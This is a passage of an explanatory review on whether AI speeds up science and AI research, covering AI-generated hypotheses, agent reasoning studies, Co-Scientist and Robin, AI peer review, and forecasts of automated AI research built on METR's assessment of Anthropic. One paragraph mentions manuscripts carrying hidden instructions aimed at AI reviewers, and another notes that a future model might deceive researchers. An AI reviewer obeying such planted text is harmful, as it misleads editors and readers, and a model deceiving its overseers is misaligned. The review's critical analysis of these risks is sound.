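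Scientists may narrow the range again when they choose which hypotheses to pursue. How likely a hypothesis seemed to be true affected their willingness to pursue it more than twice as much as its novelty did. Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to pursue AI hypotheses, even when they rated them just as highly. The scientists knew that AI had written the hypotheses and didn't rate any human ones for comparison, so we can't tell from the ratings whether AI or human hypotheses are better.

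### What happens when researchers carry out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did compare the two. They randomly assigned 43 researchers in language processing an idea from either a human expert or an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the papers. Other reviewers had already scored the ideas themselves, also out of ten:

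| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas were rated higher than the human ideas as proposals, but their ratings fell significantly more once researchers carried them out. The AI ideas were then rated lower, though with only 43 projects that final difference could be due to chance.

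Some of the fall probably comes from how the agent chose its ideas. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The winner of such a search tends to look better than it is, as with backtested trading strategies. The human experts had no such pool to choose from. In Si and colleagues' data, an idea's scores before and after the work were in most cases only weakly related, so the first reviews had low predictive validity.

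*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) used newer models than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, and had GPT-5 write and run the code for their ideas. Between 42% and 78% of the ideas ran successfully, depending on the model and task. On each of two problems in training AI models, the best of 50 ideas from the model Qwen3-235B beat the standard solution. Those problems produce a score automatically, so a researcher can discard the other 49 ideas with little effort, which a biologist who has to grow cells for each idea can't do.

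*The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) compared 912 economics papers written entirely by AI with 41 human papers from two leading journals. An AI judge preferred the human paper in 82.9% of pairings. Li attributes about 71% of the gap to weaker ideas and the rest to weaker execution. Nearly three quarters of the AI papers compared how outcomes changed in places with and without a new policy, a method that only 24% of the human papers used.

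AI models also made the quality scores in Li's study. The ones that scored ideas were trained on past publication decisions, so they may have given higher scores to ideas that resemble work top journals already accept. Seven of the AI papers scored above the typical human paper on both ideas and execution, but someone would still have to find them. A referee who accepted all seven and only 5% of the other 905 would accept 52 papers, 45 of them below that standard.

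### Whether AI agents reason scientifically

When nobody will repeat an experiment, readers have to trust that the researcher took contrary evidence seriously. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents do this by running GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks ranging from setting up molecular simulations to identifying unknown chemicals.

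In 68% of the records, the agent ignored some of the evidence it had gathered. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it. It revised a belief in response to contradicting evidence in only 26%. On the hardest chemistry tasks, an agent's chance of succeeding in all of four to six attempts was below 5%, roughly the chance of getting heads on that many coin tosses in a row.

Better models solved more of the tasks, but their reasoning followed much the same pattern. Changing the software around the model made little difference, and agents improved on the hard tasks only when the researchers gave them almost all of a successful solution.

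Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, labelled the steps in the records and may have mislabelled some. The 68% figure is also hard to judge without the same figure for human scientists, who ignore inconvenient results too. All three models are older than those that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026. The newer models may have better habits, but their proofs aren't evidence of that, because a proof checker would have rejected any that contained mistakes.

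### Co-Scientist and Robin

The strongest successes have come from systems that work with human scientists. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which several Gemini-based agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. Scientists have tested the system's suggestions in the laboratory in three cases.

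In the first, it proposed existing drugs and drug combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Several killed leukaemia cells in a dish at doses realistic for patients. In the second, it suggested new targets for treating liver scarring, and treatments aimed at those targets reduced scarring in small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory.

The third case was a test with a known answer. Researchers at Imperial College London had worked out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, but had not yet published the finding. They asked Co-Scientist the same question, and it proposed their explanation, that the DNA uses the tails of many different viruses. Because the finding was unpublished, the model is unlikely to have memorised it. But the researchers had already found a question with an interesting answer.

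Gottweis and colleagues include scientists at Stanford, Imperial College and Houston Methodist as well as Google, so the experience of outside laboratories is some evidence, although they were collaborators rather than independent critics. The laboratory results are better evidence than the system's own rankings. Its hypotheses reportedly kept rising in the tournament as it used more computing, but an AI judge decided the matches. Bao and colleagues found that AI judges rate AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. One judge gave the AI hypotheses an average score of 7.3, compared with 6.2 for the authors'.

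Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, also analyses the results of its experiments. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked it to find a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It searched the literature and suggested drugs that might help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. FutureHouse's scientists tested five candidates, gave Robin the data, and then tested ten more. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

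According to Robin's analysis, ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, but people who analysed the same experiment got 1.75-fold. Both results favour the drug, but a company deciding whether to pay for a trial would view them very differently. The idea wasn't entirely new. Robin had found a paper showing that a similar drug has this effect on the same kind of cell, and its contribution was to connect that result to the disease. The evidence so far comes only from cells in a dish.

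### Whether more papers mean more progress

In 2025 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that science can produce more without progressing faster. As Castellacci and colleagues summarise the argument, publications have increased enormously over the past century, while measures of breakthroughs and disruption have stayed flat. Something other than writing papers must therefore be limiting progress, and AI that speeds up only the writing will widen the gap between output and progress.

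The argument depends partly on how well anyone can measure disruption. The best-known measure assumes that a disruptive paper makes earlier work unnecessary. Each later paper that cites a given paper counts as 1 if it cites none of that paper's own references and as -1 if it cites any of them, and the score is roughly the average. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that the average score had fallen by more than 90% since 1945.

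But the score also depends on citation habits. Suppose 15 later papers cite a discovery, and five of them also cite its references. The score is (10 − 5)/15, or 0.33. If authors start citing more background work, and five more of the 15 papers also cite those references, the score falls to −0.33, although the discovery is the same. In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues blamed the decline on a database error, since papers recorded without references automatically get the top score and many of these are old. Park and colleagues replied that the decline remains after correcting for this.

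Measured outcomes are better evidence, but their trends differ between fields. Weather forecasts became much more accurate over decades in which new drugs became far more expensive to develop. Science therefore has no single rate of progress against which to judge AI's effect.

Flat progress also wouldn't show that the extra papers were useless. If each advance takes twice as much research as the one a generation before, a field has to double its output to keep the same pace. Castellacci and colleagues cite research arguing that ideas are getting harder to find, and note that the claim is disputed. Kapoor and Narayanan's case is strongest if extra papers do harm. Johan Chu and James Evans found some support for this in 2021. In fields that publish more papers, citations concentrate on work that is already famous, and new papers rarely become widely cited. This is a correlation, and no experiment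 can show what would have happened with fewer papers.

The value of extra studies also depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two studies have a correlation of *c*, the variance of the average error of *n* studies, compared with that of one study, is

*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*

Averaging ten independent studies reduces the variance to 10% of a single study's. If the correlation between the studies' errors, *c*, is 0.1, no number of studies can reduce the variance below 10%, and if *c* is 0.8, even a million studies only reduce it to 80%. Castellacci and colleagues cite error correlations above 0.8 between leading AI models in chemistry and physics. Studies that use different data would probably share fewer errors, but a thousand AI-run studies could still provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones.

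### Whether checking is gaining on production

An AI system can now write a paper in less time than people take to review it. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mentions one system that wrote papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 in 228 hours, or one every 2.3 hours. In Si and colleagues' experiment, each short paper got about four reviews at 52 minutes and $50 each, for a total of 3.7 hours and $210 per paper.

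Conferences have also begun to use AI for reviewing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, describe a large trial at AAAI, a major AI conference. But AI reviewers are still poor at some of the most important judgements. Bao and colleagues asked three AI systems from 2025 to rate the same hypotheses as the scientists. The correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35, mainly because the systems gave nearly everything a fairly good score. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research showing that AI reviews concentrate on technical validity and give too little attention to novelty.

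Human reviewers don't set a high standard for AI judges to meet. Across 26,731 conference submissions, Bao and colleagues found that two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When asked to pick the better of two hypotheses instead of scoring each one, the AI systems agreed with the scientists 53% to 61% of the time, but their choices changed when the question was reworded. A small model that Bao and colleagues trained on scientists' ratings reached 69% agreement on novelty in biology. These figures come from different tasks, so they don't show that the model is a better reviewer than a person, but they suggest that training can improve AI judges.

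Authors can also learn to get higher scores from an AI reviewer without improving their research. Wang and colleagues cite manuscripts that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers, and experiments in which changing a paper's presentation but not its evidence raised its score. An AI reviewer that performs well in a test may therefore do worse once authors can practise on it.

Repeating the analysis is a stronger check than reading the paper. In a 2025 experiment, Abel Brodeur and colleagues assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and asked them to reproduce published social science results and look for errors. Teams that worked without AI found on average 1.1 more major errors than teams that left most of the work to ChatGPT, and 0.7 more than teams that used it as an assistant. Newer agents seem more capable, judging by Gao and Xiao's re-examination of management studies. But nobody has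 established how many errors these agents miss or how many sound results they reject.

For now, checking is falling behind the production of research overall. Wang and colleagues conclude that trustworthy evaluation is the main constraint, and Kong and colleagues conclude that AI can produce plausible research faster than it can verify it. Checking has the best chance of catching up on errors that a program can find by looking up a source or redoing a calculation, but only if journals run the program. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million medical papers that found one invented reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, ten times the rate in 2023. Software could have caught most of those before publication by searching a database for each reference.

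## Putting speed and quality into a forecast of AI-accelerated research

AI researchers can test many of their ideas quickly. They can try a new training method by training a model with it and measuring the model's performance, without waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover. They also use AI models for much of this work, so better models help build the next ones. To forecast how fast AI research will progress, people have to estimate how many more experiments AI will let researchers run and how much more they will learn from each.

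### How the AI Futures model works

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind a scenario called *AI 2027*. The group published the model in December 2025 and revised it in August 2026. Greatly simplified, the central idea is

research effort = number of experiments × value of each experiment

When AI writes the code, researchers can run more experiments, but only until they run out of *experiment compute*, the computing power available for running them. Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable, because the researchers choose more promising ones and learn more from the results. (A valuable experiment isn't the same as a reliable one. A researcher with good taste may choose experiments that usually fail, because the few that succeed are worth so much.)

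The model forecasts when AI will reach these milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace a company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Match the best human's research taste and fully automate AI software research |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Beat the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and its median researcher |
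| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Beat the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between them and the median professional |

The later dates depend on when the Automated Coder arrives. In December the forecasters dated it by extrapolating the length of coding task that AI can complete. In August they gave more weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the simplest version of their method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles every *d* months. If the uplift is *U* today and has to reach *U*<sub>AC</sub>, the wait in months is

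*t* = *d* × log₂((*U*<sub>AC</sub> − 1) / (*U* − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put today's uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the required uplift at 20. Reaching the required uplift takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028. If today's uplift is instead 1.04, which he considered roughly the lowest plausible value, the same formula gives spring 2030.

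The forecasters say that only some of the numbers in the model are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo's estimates of today's uplift and its growth draw partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff. The required uplift of 20 is a judgement, and the numbers for taste are largely judgement too. Eli Lifland, another forecaster, assumes that an experiment is worth about four times as much when the best researcher chooses it as when a median researcher does. He raised that figure from 3.7 in August, along with his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, after seeing early results from a new test of research taste.

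### A worked example

Suppose that coding takes 40% of the research cycle and that AI makes it four times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the whole cycle becomes 1/(0.6 + 0.1), or 1.43, times as fast. If AI also helps the researchers choose experiments that are worth 1.5 times as much, they make progress 1.43 × 1.5, or 2.1, times as fast. The table extends the example to instant coding and to AI that raises a median researcher's taste to the level of the best:

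| | Same experiments | Each worth 1.5 times as much | Each worth 4 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding 4 times as fast | 1.43 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| Instant coding | 1.67 | 2.5 | 6.7 |

Once coding is four times as fast, further speed adds little. Better taste can keep adding more in this example because it doesn't require more experiments or computing power, so the forecasters expect taste to matter most after AI has automated coding.

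Better models also speed up research on their successors, and the forecast depends heavily on whether this loop speeds up or slows down. Suppose each doubling of AI capability makes research *a* times as productive, but the next doubling takes *b* times as much research because the easy ideas are gone. Each doubling then takes *b*/*a* times as long as the one before. If *b* is 2, *a* is 3 and the first doubling takes a year, the next two take 8 months and 5.3 months, and an endless series of doublings would fit into three years, though in reality some limit would stop it. If *a* is only 1.5, the second doubling takes 16 months and progress slows.

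In the fastest runs of the AI Futures model, better taste alone keeps *a* above *b*. In other runs, the loop stalls until the company gets more computing power. With Lifland's December parameters, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year.

### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

The most detailed outside study of whether this acceleration has begun is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about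 twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 it has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

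METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. With the all-developer figure of 1.4, the same calculation gives about 1.3.

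Outsiders can't settle which is closer because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping its competitors. Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In its private report, the central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

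A one-off jump could also look like a faster trend. Anthropic's Mythos models scored far above their predecessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone would fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but points out that the unreleased models in METR's data don't fit that pattern. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well. If that is right, progress did accelerate, but by less than METR's headline figure.

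Progress has also sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found an acceleration in 2024 on three of four measures. The exception was a measure based on coding problems with only five attempts and no outside tools. The acceleration coincided with the first reasoning models, when developers began using much more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Popst, commenting on an online forum, argues that the current acceleration may likewise be temporary, because companies are scaling up expensive methods from a very low starting point. METR's 80% figure is the main evidence against this, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

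### What a doubling implies about individual researchers

If AI doubles the pace at which models improve, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress and computing power grows no faster than before, researchers must find better methods three times as fast to supply all the extra progress. If methods normally contribute two-thirds, researchers must find them 2.5 times as fast.

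Researchers need experiments as well as time to find these methods. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of labour times compute. Tripling progress with the same compute then takes nine times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so she estimates that an uplift of perhaps 10 is needed by October. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12.

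That match is weaker evidence than it seems, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which open-source developers could use AI on some tasks but not on others. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, recalls that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had little practice with AI and used much weaker models than today's, so the trial is better evidence about the reliability of self-reports than about how much AI speeds up work now.

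In March 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a median productivity uplift of 4x. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this figure, taken literally, would mean the company gained as much from AI as from having its technical staff work four hours for every hour that passed, with no burnout or loss of quality. The author thought an uplift that large very unlikely. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, had also judged that a staff survey gave little evidence about risk because of its small sample, broad questions and framing.

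Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the amount of code that researchers produce. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose coding took half of their time before AI, and that research output is

*Y* = code<sup>0.5</sup> × other work<sup>0.5</sup>

Eight times as much code then gives √8, or 2.8, times as much research. Amdahl's law would give less, because under it each piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work. If that were strictly true, and coding took half the researchers' time, they could never have more than doubled their code. They produced eight times as much, so either they substituted code for some of the other work, or much of the new code is less valuable than the old code.

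The second possibility is serious. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as wordy as before, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and the formula gives an uplift of 2.1. Some of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa mentions a colleague's tool for drawing a project's dependencies, which nobody would have written by hand. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

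These estimates sound contradictory partly because they measure different things:

| What people measured | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' speed in a randomised trial | Early 2025 | About 20% slower with AI |
| Self-reported output of Anthropic staff | March 2026 | 4 times (median) |
| Code merged per Anthropic contributor | Spring 2026 | 8 times the 2021–2024 level |
| Informal self-reports at Anthropic | Autumn 2026 | About 12 times |
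| Growth of Anthropic's capability index | October 2025 to October 2026 | 1.9 times the earlier rate |

Only the last row measures the result of the research. Kwa cites a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed-up of AI research equals the labour uplift to the power of 0.55, if compute stays the same. An uplift of 2.8 then speeds up research by a factor of 1.8, and an uplift of 12 by a factor of 3.9. By this formula, reporting the 12 as the acceleration of AI progress would overstate it threefold, even if all staff had judged their own uplift correctly.

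### Pretraining loss

Benchmarks cover a limited set of tasks, so researchers also track how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called *pretraining*. The model's *loss* is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that predicts better has a lower loss.

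In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose by 2% a year before the change and by 17% a year after it.

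The factor of seven is large partly because the old rate was low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The models improved enormously in that time, mostly through later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Loss was therefore a poor guide to the capability of OpenAI's models for several years, and if loss improves seven times as fast, capability won't necessarily do the same.

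The break in the trend may also have a simple explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power it already had. If so, the fall in loss is mostly catching up and is little evidence of AI doing research. Mowshowitz also mentions, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code was small.

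Other measures of capability show no matching break. To explain this, METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article. If so, a model could become much better at predicting text without a matching rise in its benchmark scores.

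### Whether AI's research judgement is improving

Most of this evidence concerns speed. In an April 2026 document that Kwa quotes, Anthropic described the acceleration from its models as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". If that is still true, AI is increasing the number of experiments much more than the value of each.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgement directly by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, which an AI model had written, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time. Anthropic's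 Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol did about as well as guessing.

With only 92 pairs, someone tossing a coin would match Fable 5's score about one time in 25. The test is therefore too small to show which model has the best judgement, but it suggests that all of them did worse than the researchers. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on a set of pairs in which the two proposals addressed different research questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, the models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

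In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, by contrast, the same model, Claude Opus 5, matched human experts on research taste. P-Zero used tasks with verifiable answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. The TASTE benchmark treats researchers' preferences as the correct answers, so both results could be right. A model may have learned to predict which experiments work without sharing researchers' views about which are worth doing.

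It isn't obvious which test is better for forecasting. Researchers' preferences can be a poor guide to how an idea turns out, as in Si and colleagues' experiment. Verifiable tasks avoid that problem, but they leave out research whose value takes years to become clear. The AI Futures model requires an estimate of how much more a company learns from an experiment when an AI chooses it. Neither test measures this, but a trial could if it gave human and AI researchers the same computing budget and compared the models they produced.

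### Forecasts of superhuman AI researchers in 2027

METR's assessment had a large effect on the AI Futures Project's forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that by November all the project's members thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

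They reached the 2027 date in several ways. A straight-line extrapolation of recent progress in research taste gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating staff reports of uplift from AI gives mid-2028. They also ran the full AI Futures model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its usual rate by November 2026. In the median run, the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in February 2027.

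Discarding the runs that don't match won't fix a model that is itself wrong. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November, and a model that gives such low odds to something that then happens may be wrong. The remaining runs tend to have fast progress built in for other reasons, such as AI that already has the taste of a median human researcher. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. They investigated why their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

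The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, since several of them use data from the same company. In August Kokotajlo had been encouraged because three methods of dating the Automated Coder gave nearly the same answer. Within three months new evidence had moved the group's forecasts considerably. The December 2025 version of the model had moved the forecast for fully automated coding in the opposite direction, making it three to five years later than in the previous model, mostly because of changes to the modelling rather than new data. Since the group's forecasts have moved by years within a year, they can't be accurate to within months.

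Other experts have given much later dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics, whose median date for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do broadly what people can, was 2047 or 2116 depending on the definition. Their answers also varied greatly depending on whether they were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year that matched a given probability. The same post cites combined forecasts from two public prediction sites, which gave even odds of artificial general intelligence by 2030. The academics answered before the progress of the past three years, and their question was much broader than AI research, so someone could consistently expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 and superhuman lawyers much later. But Lifland and colleagues expect the rest of white-collar work to follow quickly, about twenty years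 before the earlier of the survey's two dates.

### The case for bottlenecks and the replies

How soon AI can take over AI research depends largely on whether something other than labour limits that research. Amdahl's law applies here too, and waiting for experiments to run is the step most likely to hold researchers back. A company with ten times as many ideas but no more chips would have to leave most of those ideas untested.

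Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the evidence now rules out the strongest version of this view. If experiment compute were already limiting the pace of research, extra labour would have made little difference, but Anthropic roughly doubled its pace while its compute grew no faster than before. He still considers it plausible that compute will become the limit a little later. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

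Researchers may also be able to work around a shortage of computing power by choosing questions that need smaller experiments, as the forecasters suggested in December, or by stopping failing runs earlier. But Davidson mentions that small experiments might not be enough, because some methods may show their value only when a company trains a very large model. In that case, progress would depend on how fast companies can build data centres, however good their AI researchers were.

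Developing taste may itself require experiments. People become good at choosing experiments by running many and seeing which ones work, and an AI system that can run only as many as its human colleagues may not learn much faster than they do. A company can, however, train one model on the records of every experiment its staff have run, including unpublished failures, and every copy of the model then has the same experience. P-Zero's results suggest that models have already acquired some taste, whether from such records or in another way. But old records can't show how a method behaves at a scale that nobody has tried.

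The remaining objection is that benchmarks are only a proxy for useful ability. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and says the link to broader abilities is uncertain. Anthropic's models also get nearly everything right on many older tests, which makes further progress hard to see. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

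Even a claim that progress is "twice as fast" depends on the scale used to measure it. Indexes like AECI typically treat a rise from a 50% to a 73% chance of solving a problem as the same amount of progress as a rise from 73% to 88%. This assumption is convenient, but nobody has shown that the two steps require equal gains in ability or are equally useful. A different scale could make the measured acceleration larger or smaller for the same models.

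METR replies, in effect, that it saw much more than benchmarks and that the other evidence supports the same conclusion. This should carry some weight, since METR had expected less acceleration than it found, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. People who revise their own expectations are usually responding to evidence, though readers still have to take the strength of that evidence on trust.

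Davidson is unsure whether progress will keep accelerating once AI has automated AI research. He thinks the acceleration so far is strong evidence that full automation will come soon, but only moderate evidence that each improvement will then arrive faster than the last. Even if improvements don't keep speeding up in this way, he expects automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

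### Whether AI research is a guide to medicine or social science

A speed-up in AI research doesn't carry over directly to other sciences, because AI researchers get scores quickly and can repeat most experiments whenever they have the computing power. They usually drop a false idea about training soon, because the next model trained with it does no better. Weather forecasting is similar, in that frequent outcomes let forecasters use extra speed to make more accurate predictions.

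Baig and colleagues built their test because progress on many questions in AI safety has no verifiable score. For example, researchers may need to judge whether a future model would deceive them before they can test it. A company could therefore double the pace at which its models improve without learning about their risks any faster.

Much of social science resembles AI safety in this respect. An economist can run a thousand analyses of a minimum wage in an afternoon, but the country has only one history to analyse, and no quick test shows which analysis was right. Faster AI would mainly increase the number of analyses, and with it the risk of false positives from multiple testing. AI could do more good by designing better surveys and field experiments, since those produce new data.

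Much faster discovery would shorten the drug programme in the earlier example by only about a quarter, whereas doubling the share of candidates that work would double the number of approved drugs from the same trials. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from choosing better candidates. A company can't learn to do that through quick experiments, because finding out whether each choice was right takes years.
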